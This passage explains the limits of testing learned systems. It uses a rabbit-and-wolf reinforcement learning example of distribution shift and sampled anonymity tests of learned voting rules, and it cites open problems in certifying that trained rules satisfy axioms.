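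Even this estimate assumes that the agent will meet the same mix of cases as the tester did, but the agent's own choices affect which states it visits. A well-trained rabbit rarely lets the wolf come close, so a sample of its ordinary states includes few in which the wolf is adjacent. If a faster wolf arrives, those states become common, and the old satisfaction rate is a poor guide to them. A new module can also make the old rate unreliable by producing combinations of Q-values that the tester never sampled.

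Testing only sampled cases can also miss faults. Fifty shuffles of a 55-voter profile cover almost none of its possible orders, so passing the anonymity test means only that those 50 shuffles caused no change. Anil and Bao warn against relying on learned voting rules in practice without first carefully analysing their worst-case behaviour. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* lists two unsolved problems: how to certify that a trained rule obeys an axiom beyond the tested cases, and how to ensure that it still does when voters' preferences change.
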